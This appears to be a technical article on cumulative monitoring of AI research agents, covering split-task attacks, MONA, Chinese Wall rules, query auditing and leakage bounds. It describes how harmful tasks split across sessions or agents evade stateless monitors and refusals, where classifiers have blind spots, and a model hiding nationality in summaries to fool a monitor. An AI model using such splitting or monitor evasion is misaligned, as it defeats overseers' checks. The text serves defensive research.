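# Monitoring AI research across sessions, instances and whole research programmes

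## Why checking each step can miss a forbidden result

An AI system can reach a forbidden research result through steps that each look harmless. It may take those steps months apart, or many copies of it may take them at the same time. Checking each step before it happens, which is the more common practice, can therefore miss the result. Cumulative monitoring supplements these checks by judging the accumulated work. Some methods record what a user or agent has gathered so far, some compare many accounts and copies, and some audit a whole research programme.

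### How a research agent works

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. At each turn, the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a call to a tool, such as a search engine or a command line (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*). The tool's output then becomes part of the conversation for the next turn. A research agent uses this loop to read papers, write code, launch experiments and read the results.

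A model's context is the text it can take into account at one time, and its size is limited. As the limit approaches, software around the model deletes or summarises old material, so the early part of a long job may have left the context before the job ends. Wang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, compared five ways of managing the context and found that most of the benefit came from preventing failures when the context overflowed.

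A session is one continuous run of a model with its own context. The context normally disappears when the session ends, so anything that persists must be stored elsewhere. The developer Anthropic calls this loss of context the core challenge of long-running agents, in a passage that VentureBeat quoted. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives an agent files that it can write in one session and read in another, and its *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes agents that share what they have learned with each other. Developers use such storage to build agents that work indefinitely. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes one that sleeps most of the time, wakes when an event arrives, does its work, saves a record and goes back to sleep.

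An instance is one running copy of a model, and many can work at once. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked on its own isolated machine without internet access, claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database, and merged its work into a shared code repository. The finished proof was nearly two million lines long, far more than any one agent's context could hold. This project was legitimate, but it shows that a team of agents can complete a result without any one of them ever seeing the whole of it at once.

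### What a monitor does and how to score it

A monitor is a separate system, often another language model, that reads an agent's activity and flags what looks harmful. For example, Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes classifiers that detect possible misuse in requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, after which a different model takes over the reply. Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by its view (the part of the record it receives), its cadence (when it checks) and a scoring function that assigns a number to how suspicious the activity is. The monitor raises a flag when the score reaches a threshold chosen by the operator. A stateless monitor judges one message or session without keeping anything from earlier ones, whereas a stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier sessions and uses it in later judgments.

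The usual measures of a monitor's quality all come from one table of counts. The numbers here are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 18 | 882 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor catches, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, 60 of 78, or 77%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 18 of 900, or 2%.

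Precision depends heavily on how common harm is. Suppose only 10 sessions in 10,000 are harmful and the monitor has the same recall and false-positive rate as before. It catches 6 harmful sessions and flags about 200 harmless ones, so its precision drops to 3%. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues report recall at a false-positive rate below 10% rather than F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

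All of these figures change with the threshold, but AUC does not. AUC is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the same benchmark, monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on attacks in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, but all the pieces of each attack were in one transcript.

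What counts as a case also matters. A case can be an action, a session or a campaign, which is all the sessions that serve one hidden objective. A monitor may judge every session correctly and still miss every campaign.

### Approval of single steps

Step-level approval means that a reviewer, who can be a person, checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long required its user's approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of such requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company also tested 1,053 paid participants in a coding environment, where one permission request per session showed a plainly dangerous command. The participants caught it 13.6% of the time. Their detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty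 or more requests.

A classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic made it the default reviewer on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its two stages. The first is fast, answers yes or no, and errs towards blocking. Anything it blocks goes to a slower second stage, which reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, they let 17% through, though that sample is very small.

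Those figures are respectable for the dangers the classifier is meant to stop, such as deleted data, leaked secrets and disabled logging, but it is less suited to catching a forbidden research result. File edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because people can review them later through version control, so much of the code for a new training method might never reach it. When the classifier does check an action, it also sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls from the current transcript. The design keeps one running count, which stops the agent and brings in a human after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Permitted steps don't add to that count, even if together they produce a forbidden result.

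Delegation further limits what is visible to a monitor. When an agent delegates part of its task to a subagent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, and the delegated tasks then "look fully authorized". Anthropic therefore adds a check at the moment of delegation, while the user's request is still available for comparison.

### A forbidden method in five parts

Suppose that a laboratory forbids its AI systems to develop a certain method of training models. The method is fictional and its content does not matter. It has five components, A to E. Each has ordinary uses and is permissible alone, and only the five together make up the restricted result. A permissible piece of this kind is a fragment. (Real fragments rarely divide so cleanly, and there are formulas for how much a series of permitted answers gives away.)

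One agent can produce the fragments in separate sessions over several months. It produces A in January, B in February and so on until E in May, with hundreds of unrelated sessions in between. An overseer who reads the May session sees a request for E with a sensible reason and approves it. The approval is correct under the rules, because E is permissible and the sessions that would change the overseer's assessment ended weeks or months earlier.

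The components of a forbidden result can also be developed in parallel. Five copies of the model might each work on one component during the same afternoon, perhaps under five accounts. Even a perfect memory of each account would not help an overseer, because the missing information is in four other sessions that are still open.

Finally, they can come from five projects in one laboratory, each with its own staff and publishable aim. Reviewers of the first project may know its entire history, including every session and instance, but they will find only A.

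A cumulative monitor must be able to link activity across time, across instances and across projects. A tool that makes one of these links may be useless for the others. Even a flawless stateless monitor would correctly approve the five steps each time and miss the campaign they form.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much splitting a task across sessions helps an attacker. They divided two harmful tasks, making a phishing kit and making an incendiary device, into innocent-looking pieces. They gave the same pieces to nine models in a single prompt, over several turns of one conversation, or distributed among fresh agents that shared no conversation history. An attempt succeeded if it yielded about half of the items on a checklist. The average success rate rose from 18.7% with a single prompt to 26% with one conversation and 37.4% with separate agents, and refusals accounted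 for fewer of the failures. Two of the models showed no meaningful rise. With 20 runs for each combination of model, task and delivery method, the experiment is too small to rank the models, but the overall increase is clear.

Isak and Dressman also ran a stateless monitor, one session at a time, on 336 test cases. Its flags were almost always right (96.2% precision), but it missed more than half of the attacks (44.6% recall).

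Nobody has yet run a direct test of this kind on AI research, so applying the phishing result to the five-component method is an inference. Research may be even harder to monitor, because components A to E are all assumed to be routine research, while a copy of a real company's login page is a little suspicious by itself. That may be why the stateless monitor caught as much of the phishing as it did.

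### Training on approval alone

A stricter form of step-level approval operates during training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, and training strengthens those that lead to high reward. Reward from late steps also strengthens the early steps that made it possible, so a model can learn an early step whose only use is to set up a later one. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) define the harmful version, multi-step reward hacking, as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and includes at least two steps that are jointly necessary for that reward but individually insufficient. The five-component method has the same structure.

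Their remedy, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), changes the quantity that training maximises. For an action *a* in a situation *s*:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises *r*(*s*, *a*) plus the expected sum of all later rewards, usually with less weight on distant ones.
- MONA maximises *r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*), where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on.

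The second line does not include later rewards. Any foresight must therefore come from the overseer, and the agent gains nothing by preparing a trick that would raise its reward three steps later.

In one experiment, a Gemini model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It made the same finances sound worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale that runs to 1, yet the decisions scored higher than is possible without knowledge of nationality.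 When the researchers changed only the nationality, performance fell sharply, which showed that nationality was driving the decisions. The MONA model trained with the same supervision and did not learn to do this.

The results are clearer in a simpler environment, a small grid game where an agent can block a camera and then score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed from the published data that ordinary training led to this cheating in 91.5% of cases and MONA in none. Heath then replaced the exact approval signal with a learned classifier, which is closer to what a real overseer could offer. The best of these runs still showed no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. The runs were very short, and Heath attributes the drop to too little optimisation.

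For the restricted method, MONA removes the incentive to produce A for the sake of E, but the overseer still rewards A with approval if it finds A useful in its own right. The same is true of B, C, D and E. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, but this does not help here because the overseer has evaluated all five steps accurately.

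MONA requires that approval not depend on the observed consequences of an action. When the researchers based approval on simulated outcomes in the loan task, the cheating came back. An overseer with a record of A to D could still refuse E without breaking this rule, because work that already exists is not a consequence of E. As with any use of MONA, an agent that learns only what its overseer can foresee would also miss good ideas that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems and present it as preparation for much stronger ones.

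### A steering user and a system with its own goal

A person who knows the whole plan may be behind the five fragments, steering agents that have no information about it. Isak and Dressman studied this situation. The agents' reasoning would reveal little because it doesn't contain the plan. The stated purpose of a request is also weak evidence, since a user can write any purpose into a prompt. The useful evidence is what the entity (the user, organisation or agent to which a monitor attributes several sessions) has obtained so far, and which other accounts belong to it. The user also takes the finished pieces away, so the provider has no assembled product to inspect and must reconstruct one from its own logs.

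The other possibility is that the research system itself pursues the result although nobody asked for it. Something must then carry the aim from one session to the next, such as a memory file, a note in a shared database or a message between instances. It could also be a tendency that training has built into every copy, in which case the copies might not need to communicate. An investigator would look for steps that no instruction explains, read the stored notes, and run tests like the one with the changed nationality, which alter a single fact and measure whether the system's later choices change. The laboratory can investigate its own system more easily than the provider can investigate an outside user, because the code, notes and results remain on machines the laboratory controls.

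MONA helps only when the system has its own goal, and then only partly. It removes the incentive that reinforcement learning creates for such strategies, but Farquhar and colleagues concede that a model may pursue them for other reasons. It doesn't help when a user is steering the system, because an agent without any long-term plan would still hand over all five components if the user asked for them one at a time and each request was approved.

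A forbidden result can also build up without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks of single agents might compound into unwanted results for a whole group. Five honest projects could also complete A to E by coincidence. A monitor that only joins the fragments would raise the same flag in each of these situations. Deciding whether to close an account, halt a model or call a meeting of the project leaders requires further evidence about who or what, if anyone, was aiming at the result.

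## How to work out what a series of permitted answers reveals

A monitor that judges accumulated work must work out what several permitted answers reveal together. Database security researchers have studied this problem since at least the 1970s. A statistical database holds private records and answers only general questions about them, such as how many people in a group have an illness. Its owner must decide whether the next answer, combined with all the earlier ones, would reveal someone's private information. The resulting theory gives cumulative monitoring some of its methods and includes proofs of what those methods can't do.

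### Two totals and one salary

Suppose a company database gives the total salary of any group of ten or more employees, but never the salary of one person. Ana works in a department of twelve. A user asks for the department's total and gets 720,000, then asks for the total of everyone except Ana and gets 655,000. Both groups are large enough, so both answers follow the rules. The difference is Ana's salary, 65,000.

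In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork gives a medical example. One question asks how many people in a database have the sickle cell trait, and another asks how many people not named X have it. The difference between the two answers reveals whether Mr X has the trait. Encrypting the data would not help, because the database is working as intended.

The owner could add a small random error to each answer, but a user who repeats the question can average the errors away. Storing the first answer and reusing it is not enough, because the user can reword the question, and if the query language is rich enough, no program can always tell whether two questions are equivalent. A monitor that reads research requests in ordinary English has at least as much trouble recognising a repeated request.

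### Permission that depends on history

A system can also base permission on what the user has already seen. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised such a rule from the financial industry, where a market analyst with inside knowledge of one company must not advise its competitor. In the United Kingdom, the Stock Exchange's version had the force of law.

In their model, all the files about one company form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict-of-interest class. An analyst may open a file in either of two cases:

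- The analyst has already opened files about the same company.
- The analyst has not yet opened any file in that conflict-of-interest class.

A new analyst can open any file. If she starts with Oil Company A, she can still read about Bank A, because banks and oil companies do not compete, but the system will block Oil Company B. If she had started with Oil Company B, it would have blocked Oil Company A instead. The files are equally sensitive in both cases, so the system can't determine access from the files alone and also needs a table of which files each analyst has opened.

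Military systems of the time instead used the standard Bell–LaPadula model, which compared the user's clearance with the label on the file. Brewer and Nash describe a case that this model cannot settle. One analyst falls ill, and the managers want to give a colleague access to the same files. Whether that is safe depends on which competitors' files the colleague has already opened. Clearances and labels don't contain this information, and a stateless monitor also lacks it because it keeps no record of earlier requests.

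Brewer and Nash also insist that the "user" in their rule is a human being, not a combination of a person and a program. Otherwise, one person could open the files of both oil companies by using two programs. For the same reason, a monitor of AI agents should keep one record for the entity behind the sessions, not a separate record for each instance.

Information can also leak through a shared file. Suppose one analyst may read files on Oil Company A and Bank A, while another may read files on Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies a figure about Oil Company A into a Bank A file, the second can read it there. Brewer and Nash therefore let a user write to a company's files only if that user cannot read sensitive files about any other company. AI agents that share a database of notes can leak information in the same way, but a rule this strict would stop most of them from sharing anything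 useful.

Even in a bank, the rule can leave work undone. A firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class, and sometimes more. If five analysts cover five car makers and all five have chosen to read about Oil Company A, none of them may open the files on Oil Company B.

The rule is also stricter than necessary for the fictional training method with components A to E. If a laboratory put all five in one conflict class, each entity could obtain only one of them. Putting only D and E in a class would still prevent anyone from completing the method, which requires both, but the laboratory would then have to refuse everyone with an ordinary use for the pair. A capability inventory, which lists the components an entity has obtained, allows a more flexible limit.

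Another weakness is that the table covers only what users have read on the system, so it has no record of what an analyst learned about Oil Company A from a friend. Brewer and Nash also assume that the firm can disguise a company's data well enough for general use, and they leave aside the problem of inferring where disguised data came from.

US secrecy rules address inference more directly. Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of items that are each unclassified. The compilation must reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the order's usual standards for classification and that the individual items do not reveal. Components A to E would fit this description well. However, officials can use this authority only if they notice that the items belong together.

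*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar definition for privacy law. It calls a harm compositional if every step is lawful by itself, the harm would not have happened if any step were missing, and the whole chain breaks the rules of the setting in which the person shared the information. In the paper's example, a cancer survivor with no legal duty to declare the illness confides in a chatbot with a memory feature. The chatbot later drafts the survivor's answers to an insurance questionnaire. It leaves out the cancer but mentions regular hospital follow-ups, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk.

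KC and colleagues distinguish compositional harm from cumulative risk, in which each step adds a visible danger that a reviewer could correct. In a compositional harm, the reviewer of each step is right to approve it. Every step is by definition necessary, so refusing any one of them prevents the harm. The hard cases are those where no single company ever holds all the pieces.

### Refusals that reveal the secret

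In query auditing, an auditor compares each new question with all the earlier questions and answers, and refuses it if the answer, combined with the earlier ones, would reveal a secret. In the salary example, the auditor would give the department's total salary and then refuse to give the total without Ana's.

Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, distinguish offline auditing, which looks for leaks after the questions have been answered, from online auditing, which decides whether to answer each question as it arrives. An online auditor can't just run the offline check before each answer, because a refusal also reveals information.

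Shmatikov illustrates the problem with an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. Three people each have a private number. A user asks for the sum and gets 15, then asks for the largest of the three. The auditor works out what the true answer would reveal:

- If the largest number is more than 5, the user still could not be certain of any person's number.
- The largest number cannot be less than 5, because the three would then add up to less than 15.
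- If the largest number is exactly 5, all three must be 5, and the answer would reveal every one of them.

The auditor therefore refuses only when all three numbers are 5. A user who knows how the auditor works can deduce this, so a refusal reveals all three numbers.

A refusal and a later answer can together reveal protected numbers. In another of Nissim's examples, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone learn a number to within about one point. It refuses to give the sum of the first two numbers, which shows that both are near 0 or both are near 100. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third numbers and gets 50. The second number can't be near 100, so the first two are near 0 and the third is near 50.

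Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a solution called simulatable auditing in 2005. A simulatable auditor decides whether to answer based on the earlier questions, their answers and the new question, without looking at the private data. The user has the same information and could predict every refusal, so a refusal reveals nothing new. In the example with three numbers, such an auditor would consider every set of numbers that adds up to 15. Since 5, 5, 5 is one of those sets, it would refuse to give the largest number whatever the real numbers were. The drawback is that it also refuses when the real numbers are 1, 5 and 9, although the answer 9 would have been safe.

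Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim showed that this works for questions about the largest value. It also works for sums under a definition of privacy that counts partial leaks as breaches. Under this definition, the answers must not greatly change the probability that a value lies in a small interval. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes an alternative in which the auditor works out what each refusal reveals and accounts for it in later decisions.

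These results concern numbers in a database, but AI monitors can create the same problem. Suppose a user has components A to D and has narrowed the missing component, E, down to sixteen candidates. If an assistant helps with fifteen and refuses one, the user learns which candidate is E. The user still has to develop it, but knowing which of the sixteen works could save most of the effort.

A monitor that quietly alerts a human would not reveal this immediately, although the user might infer it if the provider closed the account the next day. To make its refusals simulatable, the provider would have to base them on facts the user already knows. It could refuse all sixteen candidates or publish an exact description of what it forbids, which it may especially want to avoid.

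### Why exact checking can take too long

Even without the problem of refusals, it can be hard to work out what a set of answers reveals. One of Shmatikov's examples has four unknown values and three sums:

- *x* + *y* + *w* = 1
- *y* + *z* = 1
- *x* + *z* = 1

If the values can be any numbers, these equations have infinitely many solutions and every value remains secret. But all four values can be worked out if each is 0 or 1, where 1 means that a person has some illness. The last two equations show that *x* and *y* are equal. They can't both be 1, because the first sum would then be at least 2, so both are 0. That makes *w* and *z* both 1, so three harmless-looking totals have revealed which of the four people have the illness.

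Four values are easy to check by hand, but the number of possible databases doubles with every additional person and is over a trillion for 40 people. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan studied the general problem of whether, given the sums for various groups of yes/no attributes, any attribute has the same value in every database that fits those sums. They proved that this problem is coNP-complete, as Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) explain in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*.

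A coNP problem always has a short proof when the answer is no. If an attribute is still secret, an auditor can prove it by producing two databases that fit all the answers but disagree about that attribute. No comparable short proof is known for showing that an attribute has leaked. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in its class. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

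Jonsson and Krokhin identified which kinds of question an auditor can check quickly and showed that all the others are coNP-complete, assuming a conjecture that Bulatov and Zhuk independently proved in 2017. Jonsson and Krokhin also considered partial leaks, in which the answers narrow an attribute down to a few possible values. For some kinds of question, an auditor can quickly check whether only one value remains, but checking whether at most two remain is coNP-complete. Detecting that a secret is nearly revealed may therefore be computationally harder than detecting that it is fully revealed.

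These results are about the worst case, and some useful checks are fast. For example, a simple procedure finds every leak of the following kind. Suppose the larger of Ana's and Ben's numbers is 9, and the larger of Ana's and Carl's is 4. Ana's number is at most 4, so Ben's must be 9.

When the answers are sums of yes/no attributes, no value has leaked if each person has a partner with the opposite value who was included in exactly the same questions, because swapping the two would leave every answer unchanged. An auditor can safely use this test to decide which questions to answer, but will refuse some that could have been answered.

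A laboratory can still check a list of five known components with almost no computation. The difficulty arises when an entity can deduce one component from others. An entity that has A and B may be able to work out C without asking for it, so an exact monitor would have to compute everything that follows from the material the entity already has. Research notes and code also aren't written as neat equations. In practice, a monitor can only estimate what an entity can work out, and it will sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate.

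### Measuring a partial leak

Most fragments don't prove anything by themselves. They only make the right answer more likely. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, define a measure for this that they call impermissible information leakage. Let *p* be the strength of a user's belief in the forbidden answer before the first exchange, and *p*′ its strength after all the exchanges so far. Then:

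leakage = *p*′ log(*p*′/*p*)

The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The following table compares two users whose belief has risen ninefold.

| Belief before | Belief after | log(*p*′/*p*) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 nats | 1.98 nats |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 nats | 0.02 nats |

The logarithm alone gives both users the same score, although one is now nearly sure of the forbidden answer and the other still gives it less than a 1% chance. Multiplying by *p*′ corrects this.

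Because of the correction, the leakage measured in separate sessions can add up to less than the leakage measured from the start. Suppose a user's belief rises from 0.001 to 0.009 in one session, to 0.09 in the next and to 0.9 in a third. A monitor that takes the belief at the start of each session as its baseline would measure 0.02, 0.21 and 2.07 nats, or 2.30 in total. Measured from the original belief of 0.001, the leakage is 6.12 nats. The definition uses this original baseline, but a stateless monitor can't, because it has no record of where the user started. The leakage it measures in the early sessions would also fall below almost any threshold.

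Glukhov and colleagues could measure belief directly because they used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, and the "user" was a small language model. They recorded the probability it assigned to the correct option before and after it consulted a larger model. With one of the small models, splitting the biology questions into permissible parts leaked 0.95 on average, compared with 0.43 for trying to trick the larger model into answering directly. Splitting also triggered fewer safety-filter flags, 0.34 per attempt compared with 1.15. Splitting leaked more for both small models in both subjects, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons.

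### Adding up many answers

A provider would like to promise that its system will never leak more than a certain amount. Glukhov and colleagues define this promise as a limit on expected leakage, the average leakage over all the replies the system might give. Their measure counts only belief in forbidden answers. A reply that makes someone confident of a harmless answer instead adds nothing, although the standard measure of shared information would count it.

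A defence meets their standard for single answers if the expected leakage stays below a limit *ε* (epsilon) in the worst case. The worst case covers every question a user could ask and every prior belief that the provider considers possible. Checking every combination of *k* questions would be impractical, so Glukhov and colleagues proved a bound that starts from the limit on one answer:

total expected leakage ≤ *kε* + *D*

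*D* measures how strongly the answers depend on each other once the forbidden answer is fixed. If there is no such dependence and *ε* is 0.05, 40 answers can reveal up to 2 nats about the forbidden answer, about enough to raise a belief from 0.1 to 0.9. To keep the total below 0.1 nats, the provider would need to lower *ε* to 0.0025. These figures are upper limits, and many users would learn far less.

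The theorem assumes a defence with no memory, because a user can always start again in a fresh context. It therefore describes what a stateless monitor can guarantee, and that guarantee weakens with each additional answer.

The term *D* is zero if, for example, every answer is a fixed function of one true value. In other cases, *D* can account for the entire leak. Suppose the secret is a yes or a no, and a user considers both equally likely. One reply gives the result of a coin toss. Another states whether the coin matches the secret, where heads matches yes and tails matches no. Neither reply reveals anything about the secret on its own, so *ε* is zero, but together they reveal it. The user's belief in the true answer rises from 0.5 to 1, a leakage of 0.69 nats, all from *D*.

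The two salary totals work similarly. Neither reveals much about Ana on its own, but subtracting one from the other does, because both include the same eleven other salaries. If the fragments of a research result also make sense only in combination, a strict limit on each answer offers little protection. The provider would also need a limit on *D*, which it can't estimate without looking at the answers together.

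The number *k* must also include the answers given to every account that the user controls. In *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, Dwork, Smith and colleagues (2017) treat analysts who share their answers as a single analyst. Five accounts that receive 40 answers each therefore count as one user with 200 answers, and the ceiling rises from 2 nats to 10. A similar theoretical result for the defending side is that several servers answering questions about the same private data must either share information about the questions they receive or answer only a few.

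### The loss of useful answers

Glukhov and colleagues give one defence that is certain to meet the limit for a single answer. It adapts randomised response, a survey technique in which people toss a coin in private to decide whether to answer an embarrassing question or a neutral one. In the adapted version, the system gives its real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns something harmless, such as a blank. To find *t*, the provider divides *ε* by the largest expected leakage that any single answer could cause. (If the result is above 1, the system can always answer.)

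Suppose the most revealing answer would leak 2 nats and the limit is 0.05. Then *t* is 0.025, and the system answers one question in 40. Blanks are useless to ordinary users, so the system keeps only 2.5% of its usefulness wherever the provider applies this defence. It leaves harmless questions unanswered as often as dangerous ones, because the most revealing question anyone could ask determines *t* for all of them.

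Even then, a user who sends the same question 40 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one real answer. If the answers are independent, the system could keep the total for 40 of them to 0.05 nats only by giving a real answer to one question in 1,600.

Nobody would run a commercial assistant this way, and a better-designed defence would waste fewer answers. Glukhov and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every defence of this kind, however clever. Take an honest user who wants to learn about some question of their own. The information that this user can gain from a reply is at most

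*ε* + *U* + *P*

where *U* is the uncertainty that would remain about the honest question if one already knew the forbidden answer, and *P* is the amount by which the reply strengthens a malicious user's belief in permissible answers. The bound holds for every forbidden question on the provider's list, so the one that gives the lowest total sets the limit.

If the honest question has nothing to do with the forbidden one, *U* is large and the user loses little. The bound is tight when the two kinds of knowledge overlap, as they usually do in the five-component example, where each component has ordinary uses. Somebody who wants only A is asking for part of the complete method, so *U* is close to zero. The system can tell this person hardly more than *ε* unless the reply also makes permissible conclusions more likely.

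A monitor with memory could distribute the loss differently, by giving A freely to people who have none of the other components and becoming stricter as an entity approaches the complete set. Most honest users would then notice no difference. The refusals would fall on people who already have several components, and some of them would be honest researchers in that field.

### When nobody knows the secret yet

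All of these methods require someone to know the secret. The auditor in the salary example can look up the salaries, Glukhov and colleagues start from a list of forbidden questions and their forbidden answers, and a laboratory that bans a known method with five known components can list those components. But a laboratory may also want to prevent discoveries that nobody has made, such as a new way for a model to hide its reasoning. It can describe the kind of result it is worried about, but it can't list the components or calculate anyone's belief in an answer that nobody has thought of.

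Unlike the more mathematical methods, the Chinese Wall rule needs only categories, so a laboratory could put two research topics in one conflict class without knowing what their combination would produce. But the rule would block a lot of harmless work, and the dangerous combination might involve a third topic outside that class.

Prior beliefs are another problem, because a provider can read the probabilities inside its own language model but not those of a human customer, who may have studied the subject for years. Dwork describes how outside knowledge can defeat a database's protections. Someone who knows that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can work out his height from a database of average heights, even though he isn't in it. An auditor could not have foreseen this without knowing the same fact. A mathematical proof extends the point to essentially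 every useful database and every definition of a privacy breach. Similarly, a user who has independently developed three of the five components of an AI research project needs only the other two from the system, so the provider's records would show only those two.

A large change in belief isn't always harmful. Dwork imagines someone who thinks everyone has two left feet. A medical database would correct this belief about every person in it without violating anyone's privacy. Similarly, a good machine learning course brings its students closer to every method in the field, including forbidden ones, so a monitor that measured only the change in belief would flag it.

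Privacy researchers responded with differential privacy, which doesn't depend on what outsiders know. It requires that removing any one person's record from the database change the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of e^*ε*. Glukhov and colleagues hope for a similar change of approach in AI safety, but their own measure still depends on beliefs before and after the answers. Differential privacy would not solve the problem either, because it hides facts about individuals while letting general facts through. A forbidden research result is a general fact, so a laboratory could not hide it by removing a single record.

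A database gives out what it already contains, whereas a research agent runs experiments and learns things that neither it nor its user knew before. To calculate the expected leakage in advance, an overseer would need a probability for each possible result. Even a failed experiment can reveal a lot if it rules out the main alternative. A monitor of research would therefore have to revise its estimate after the results arrive, even if the experiment looked harmless when the overseer approved it.

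When a laboratory can at least recognise a restricted result, the comparison of beliefs suggests a practical substitute. An evaluator could give a test model everything that an entity has accumulated, measure how often the model produces the restricted result, and then repeat the test without that material. If the success rate were 90% with the material and 10% without it, the formula would give 1.98 nats. This figure would describe how much the material helps the test model, and it might help a particular user more or less. The test would also need strict security, because every success would produce the restricted result.

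## Keeping the most suspicious fragments from past sessions

A monitor that judges requests together must choose which past requests to reread. Rereading an entity's whole history for every new request takes a lot of compute, and a long history may not fit in the judging model's context. Keeping only the latest requests is the simplest solution. Keeping the most suspicious ones is often better, but this works only if the fragments look suspicious by themselves.

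### A window over the latest requests

A rolling window contains the last *k* requests. The monitor judges them together, and each new request pushes out the oldest.

Even a very short window can help if the attack is also short. In *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) generated 12,000 artificial agent sessions. In a harmful session, the agent might read a sensitive file and then email it to an outsider. A classifier that saw only the current prompt had a recall of 15%. A window over the last three turns raised this to 55%, still with almost no false flags. The attacks lasted two to four turns, so the window covered most or all of each one.

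Another of their detectors kept running statistics, such as the number of turns between the agent first reading a sensitive file and later messaging an outsider. Its recall was 66%, and 10% of its flags were wrong. A statistic like this can preserve a fact for as long as necessary, but the designer has to know in advance which fact will matter.

Over many sessions, harmless requests push the evidence out of the window. Suppose the window holds *k* = 30 requests and a user is collecting components A to E of the fictional training method. If at least thirty unrelated requests separate each component from the next, the window never contains two components at once, and the monitor does no better than a stateless one. Anyone who uses an AI system heavily for ordinary work will space out the components this way by accident.

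This effect, called dilution, can also occur within one conversation. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding random harmless subtasks made an attack harder to recognise. Their own benchmark includes 582 attacks with a harmless request in about half of the gaps between the pieces of the attack.

### A buffer ranked by suspicion

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, replaced the window with a buffer of each user's most suspicious requests. To test it, they needed questions that an attacker would have a reason to split, meaning questions that a safe model would refuse and a weak model couldn't answer.

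GPT-4.1 rewrote questions from a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge to make them more dangerous. A rewritten question passed the filter only if several strong models agreed on the answer, a Claude model refused it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 biology questions. A smaller set covers cybersecurity.

In the attack, a weak model without safeguards split each question into smaller ones, sent these to a strong model and worked out the answer from the replies. GPT-5 gave the right answer to 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly, because it refused most of them. Splitting raised the success rate to 45.3%, and to 50.6% after the weak model had trained on harmless examples of good splitting. Splitting made the results worse on questions that the strong model did not refuse, so the gain came from avoiding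 refusals, not from the extra computation.

The fragments were hard to recognise one at a time. The test compared them with harmless requests, which were pieces of questions on similar subjects that models do answer. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, told the two apart with an AUC of 0.60, or 0.76 after training on a fifth of the data. The same training raised its AUC to 0.89 on jailbreaks, which disguise a whole harmful request instead of splitting it.

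The buffer uses this trained classifier as its first stage:

1. The classifier scores how harmful each request looks by itself.
2. The monitor keeps the *m* requests with the highest scores from the user's whole history.
3. When a new request arrives, a judge model reads the buffer, starting with the highest score, and decides whether the user is harmful.
4. If the judge says yes, the provider refuses the user's later requests.

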